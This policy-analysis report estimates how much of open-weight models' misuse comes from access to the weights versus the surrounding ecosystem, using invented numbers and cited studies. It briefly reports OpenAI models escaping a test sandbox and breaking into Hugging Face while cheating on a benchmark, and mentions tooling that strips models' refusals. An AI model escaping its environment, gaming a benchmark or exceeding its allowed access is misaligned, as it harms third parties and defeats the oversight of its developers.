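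Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the attacker had done. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run themselves before an incident, but says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

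Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI's later investigation, which Commey describes, attributed the break-in mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. That model's weights had not been published, while an open model helped with the cleanup.

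The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open weights can help a defender when hosted models refuse, but it is only one case. Nobody tested how long the providers would have taken to lift the block, or how well their models would have done the work. Hugging Face also has far more hardware and expertise than most organisations. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for defenders who couldn't run GLM-5.2.

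Defenders might get the same help without a public release. Commey suggests that providers could offer approved responders an emergency mode, or that an organisation could keep a vetted private copy of a model. A laboratory could also give selected defenders its model some months before publishing it. This protects them only if they put defences in place before adversaries find a substitute. The chance that they do so within a year is about 70% with the rates in Commey's main example, but it can fall to 11% if defenders are slow and adversaries fast.

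Hacking may also favour defenders more than most threats do, because they can use a model to find and fix their own flaws. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Astral Codex Ten is less worried, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent and governments would probably act after a first small attack, but concedes that AI could improve too quickly for a small attack to come first.

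## Separating the effect of access from the effect of the ecosystem

Publishing a model's weights gives more people a copy and lets them help one another use it. These effects are hard to measure separately because one rarely occurs without the other.

### Four conditions

| Condition | Who has the weights | Tools that existed before the model | Other people's work on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
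| Secret copy without public tools | The thief | No | No |
| Secret copy with public tools | The thief | Yes | No |
| Public file without an ecosystem | Anyone | No | No |
| Public file with an ecosystem | Anyone | Yes | Yes |

A secret copy can't have a full ecosystem, because strangers can't compress or host a model they don't have.

A theft today would fall under the second condition, since the thief can download llama.cpp. A capable model that a developer publishes today usually falls under the fourth. The first condition resembles a theft before llama.cpp existed. The third has almost no real examples. Home users came close to it in the first hours after Kimi K3's release, when llama.cpp couldn't read the files, but they could still use server software or pay a host.

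The step from the third condition to the fourth adds both the older tools, which a thief can also use, and the new work on the model.

### Counting effective users

Effective use can be estimated by dividing the people who have the weights into classes and adding up:

effective use = sum over all classes of *n* × *p*

Here *n* is the number of actors in a class who have the weights, and *p* is the probability that any one of them uses them effectively. To estimate harm instead of use, we can multiply each class's term by a factor *w*, the harm one effective user in that class does relative to one in another class.

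The numbers in this example are invented. Five capable groups and 100,000 opportunists want to use a model for the same harmful task.

| | Number | Probability without an ecosystem | Probability with an ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Opportunists | 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

If the file is public but has no ecosystem, 4 capable groups (5 × 0.80) and 50 opportunists (100,000 × 0.0005) succeed, for a total of 54. With an ecosystem, the total is 4.75 capable groups plus 5,000 opportunists, or about 5,005. The ecosystem accounts for the difference of about 4,951, which is 99% of all effective use.

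If each capable group does 10,000 times as much harm as an opportunist, the totals become 40,050 and 52,500, and the ecosystem's share falls to 24%.

| Condition | Effective users | Total with each capable group counted 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copy without public tools, one thief | 0.80 | 8,000 |
| Secret copy with public tools, one thief | 0.95 | 9,500 |
| Public file without an ecosystem | 54 | 40,050 |
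| Public file with an ecosystem | 5,005 | 52,500 |

The thief here is one of the five capable groups. The figure of 9,500 is correct only if public tools help the thief as much as a full ecosystem would. The thief lacks other people's work on the model, so the true figure would be between 8,000 and 9,500.

The ecosystem's share depends largely on how much weight a capable group gets relative to an opportunist. The share is more than half if a capable group counts for less than about 1,500 opportunists, and less than half if it counts for more. However large the weight, the share never falls below 16%, because the ecosystem also helps the capable groups a little.

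With the same numbers, how much release adds depends on whether capable adversaries would steal the model anyway. With one thief, release adds 43,000 to the weighted total, and 38,000 of that comes from the other four capable groups. If all five capable groups would have stolen the model and used public tools, theft alone would produce 47,500 and release would add only 5,000, all of it from opportunists. Only 50 of them could have used the model without the ecosystem. So if theft by capable groups is inevitable, nearly everything that release adds in this example depends on the ecosystem.

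The example covers a harmful task, but most tasks are harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who adapt open-weight models to neglected languages or to drafting medical notes. For tasks like these, more effective use is a benefit that an assessor would have to count separately.

The probabilities also depend on the cost of running the model, which neither access nor software removes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers improve models mainly by using much more computation for each request. Anyone who stole or downloaded such a model would still have to pay for that computation, directly or through a host. If only a tenth of the 5,000 opportunists could afford it, the number of effective users would fall from 5,005 to about 505.

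### Why there is no single share

The figure of 99% comes from adding access first and the ecosystem second. If the ecosystem is added first, it appears to contribute nothing, because a guide to running a model is useless to people who don't have the model. Access then accounts for all 5,005 users.

| | Ecosystem's share of effective users | Ecosystem's share of the weighted total |
|---|---|---|
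| Access added first | 99% | 24% |
| Ecosystem added first | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the two orders | 49% | 12% |

All three rows describe the same outcome. Fifty-four users need only the weights. The other 4,951 need both the weights and the help, so how we divide them between the two causes is a matter of convention.

The last row uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which it could be added. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the same method for a related problem. They modelled the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack as:

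number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They then asked how much each factor contributed to the increase caused by AI. They used logarithms because the factors multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, the first factor contributes log 2 and the second log 3, regardless of which is counted first. Using logarithms also avoids a known fault of Shapley values, which can give too little credit to an indispensable factor.

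The solution doesn't work for access and the ecosystem. Without access there are no effective users, and zero has no logarithm. Starting from a secret theft avoids the zero, but the two factors still don't simply multiply. In the invented example, the ecosystem multiplies the thief's chance of success by 1.19 and the public's effective use by about 93. On a logarithmic scale, the ecosystem's share of the increase from a theft without tools to a full release is 52% if publication is counted before the ecosystem and 2% if it is counted after.

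It is more useful to ask what would happen without one of the causes. If every host, guide and compressed copy disappeared but the weights stayed public, effective use would fall by 99%. If the developer had never published the weights and nobody had stolen them, it would be 100% lower. These percentages add up to more than 100 because many users need both the weights and the ecosystem. The first figure matters to hosts and websites deciding what to remove, and the second to a developer deciding whether to publish.

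### Existing estimates

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much of a capability's spread comes from access to weights and how much from the ecosystem, though a few papers estimate something close to it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm that a model would add if anyone could use it through an API. They then multiply the result by a number for each way of releasing the model:

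harm under a given kind of release = *s* × harm with public API access

The multiplier *s* is 1 for a public API. It can be higher for open weights because people can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. This single multiplier therefore combines the effect of access with the effect of work that most users would leave to others. Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers themselves, cite no source for them, and describe them as illustrative.

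Anterola and colleagues show how uncertain it is how much weight each group of attackers should get when estimating harm. They calculated that public API access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. About 73% of this came from common crimes such as phishing, and the rest from more skilled attackers. That would favour a low weight for capable groups, but they acknowledge that common crime dominates because of how they built their estimate. They also left out any benefit to defenders.

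Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have unrestricted access to a leading model, so their estimates begin at the point where attackers can already use it effectively. Nine cybersecurity specialists they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This suggests that quantities, including the number of opportunists, would be the hardest numbers to obtain.

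Commey's model relies on assumed values. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how many attackers could act only because a public release made it easy, and how much harm they would do.

### Widely and barely adopted releases

Researchers could replace the invented numbers by comparing public models that attracted a lot of outside work with ones that attracted little, such as Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM 4.7. People had access to both kinds, so a difference in use might come from the ecosystem.

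The two effects are hard to separate mainly because people do more work on better models. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, because users tend to choose the best model available. A good model would then have both more users and more people working on it, even if their work had no effect on adoption. Popularity can also attract work, since volunteers have more reason to compress a model that many people have asked for.

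Size also distorts the comparison. Lambert and Brand write that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Their adoption score compares models only within a size class, which removes much of this problem, but it doesn't adjust for quality. A fair comparison would also need to match models on licence, release date and the developer's reputation.

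*Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that documentation was the most consistent difference between them. Popular models' documentation more often included features such as example code and links to papers. This doesn't show that the documentation attracted users, because a developer with a good model and a large staff is also more likely to write good documentation.

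An experiment can isolate the effect of documentation by changing it and leaving the model alone. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, added detailed descriptions to 42 popular Hugging Face models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote the descriptions, taking about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, both for these models and for 92 similar models that they left unchanged.

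In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the unchanged models showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the unchanged models. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is unconvincing because they updated the two batches only a week apart, and the holiday fell within three weeks of both updates. The unchanged models should also have shown any drop over the holiday. The small number of models is a more likely reason for the difference.

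This study provides the most direct evidence available on any one part of the ecosystem. It suggests that documentation has a modest effect on downloads, at least for models that were already popular in 2022 without it. The study didn't measure whether people who downloaded the models got them working, which is where documentation might help most. Compression and hosting could have much larger effects than documentation, because they let people use models they otherwise couldn't run.

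### Leaked and licensed models

Researchers could also compare leaked models with similar ones that developers chose to release. If companies and universities avoid leaked weights, a leaked model might have a smaller ecosystem, and the difference in use would show how much the ecosystem affects use.

The known leaks are too few, and too different from their licensed counterparts, to separate the effect of access from the effect of the ecosystem. Miqu and the largest Llama 2 model are the closest pair, with the same architecture and about 70 billion parameters. But Miqu was a better model, came out six months later when the tools had improved, and was available only in compressed form. The original LLaMA and Llama 2 also differ in quality and timing. People built an ecosystem around every leaked model described earlier, so none of them shows what happens when weights are public but no ecosystem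 forms.

LLaMA seems to be the only one of these leaked models with a statistical study of what followed its release. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) tracked about 6,400 researchers who work on language models and about 4,800 programmers who contribute to large projects unrelated to AI. After Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, the researchers' activity on GitHub rose by 40% to 140% compared with the programmers', depending on the method and the period.

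The researchers' activity had already been rising faster before the announcement, so Habibi adjusted for that trend. Habibi also repeated the analysis using only the first 17 days, which ended before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The increase was smaller but still clear. Habibi had no data on which researchers used LLaMA and doesn't claim to have measured its exact effect.

The 17-day period also makes it hard to separate the effect of access from that of the ecosystem, because it includes Meta's authorised release, the leak and the first version of llama.cpp, any of which could have contributed to the increase. The study covers people who already worked on language models and were among the least likely to need help, so it provides little evidence about opportunists.

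Habibi also found a bias that affects any comparison involving licensed releases. Among 86 models, a 10-point lead over the best open model on MMLU, a 100-point test of general knowledge, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage-point lower chance that the developer would release the model openly. Licensed releases therefore tend to be models with little or no lead, while a thief would probably choose one with a large lead. If a leaked frontier model attracted more users than a typical open release, the reason might be its quality rather than the leak.

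### Before and after a new tool

Studying the same models before and after a new tool arrives avoids some of these problems, since their weights, quality and size stay the same. The clearest case is the tool that automated refusal removal in late 2025. The evidence there covers how many modified models people made, but not how many people used them.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs argues that a model is not, in practice, widely available to application developers unless someone has compressed it and copied it to other sites. Its main evidence is the growth in applications built on modified models, but better small models could also explain part of that growth.

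A stronger study would follow a fixed set of older models and compare those that gained a new tool with those that didn't. Runtimes suit this comparison because they add support for different architectures at different times. In an invented example, two models of similar size and quality each have 100 users a week. A runtime adds support for the first, and its users rise to 250 a week. The second is not yet supported, and its users rise to 140 a week over the same period. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves 110 extra weekly users attributable to the runtime.

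This comparison works only if the two models would otherwise have gained users at the same rate. Volunteers tend to support the most wanted models first, which would make the runtime look more effective than it is. Some users might also switch from the unsupported model to the supported one, so the total number of users would rise by less than 110.

Some of the data for a study like this exist. Longpre and colleagues had weekly download records from Hugging Face, though the public version of their data is less precise. A researcher would have to count the original files and the compressed copies together, because otherwise a user who switched from one to the other would look like a new user.

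When a developer releases a model in stages, researchers can also compare its use before and after the weights become public. Moonshot opened its own Kimi K3 service on 16 July 2026, eleven days before it published the weights, and Commey notes that OpenAI released its largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model. For K3, however, outside hosts and compressed copies appeared within days of the weights, so most of the later growth in use would reflect the effects of both access and the ecosystem.

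### Testing access alone

None of these comparisons covers secret copies, and there is no confirmed case of a secretly stolen frontier model to study. To fill part of this gap, a developer could give teams the weights of an unreleased, harmless model and a harmless task to complete with it. One group of teams would work without public tools, a second would have the tools, and a third would also get compressed copies, guides and a hosted version. The share of teams that succeeded in each group would replace the invented probabilities.

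Such an experiment would be practical for capable groups, because they are likely to succeed. Opportunists are much harder to test. If only 1 in 2,000 can use a model without help, as in the invented example, a trial with 100 of them has a 95% chance of producing no successes. Even a rough estimate would require thousands of participants, and volunteers may be more skilled or more patient than real opportunists. The experiment also would not show how many opportunists exist or how much harm they would do.
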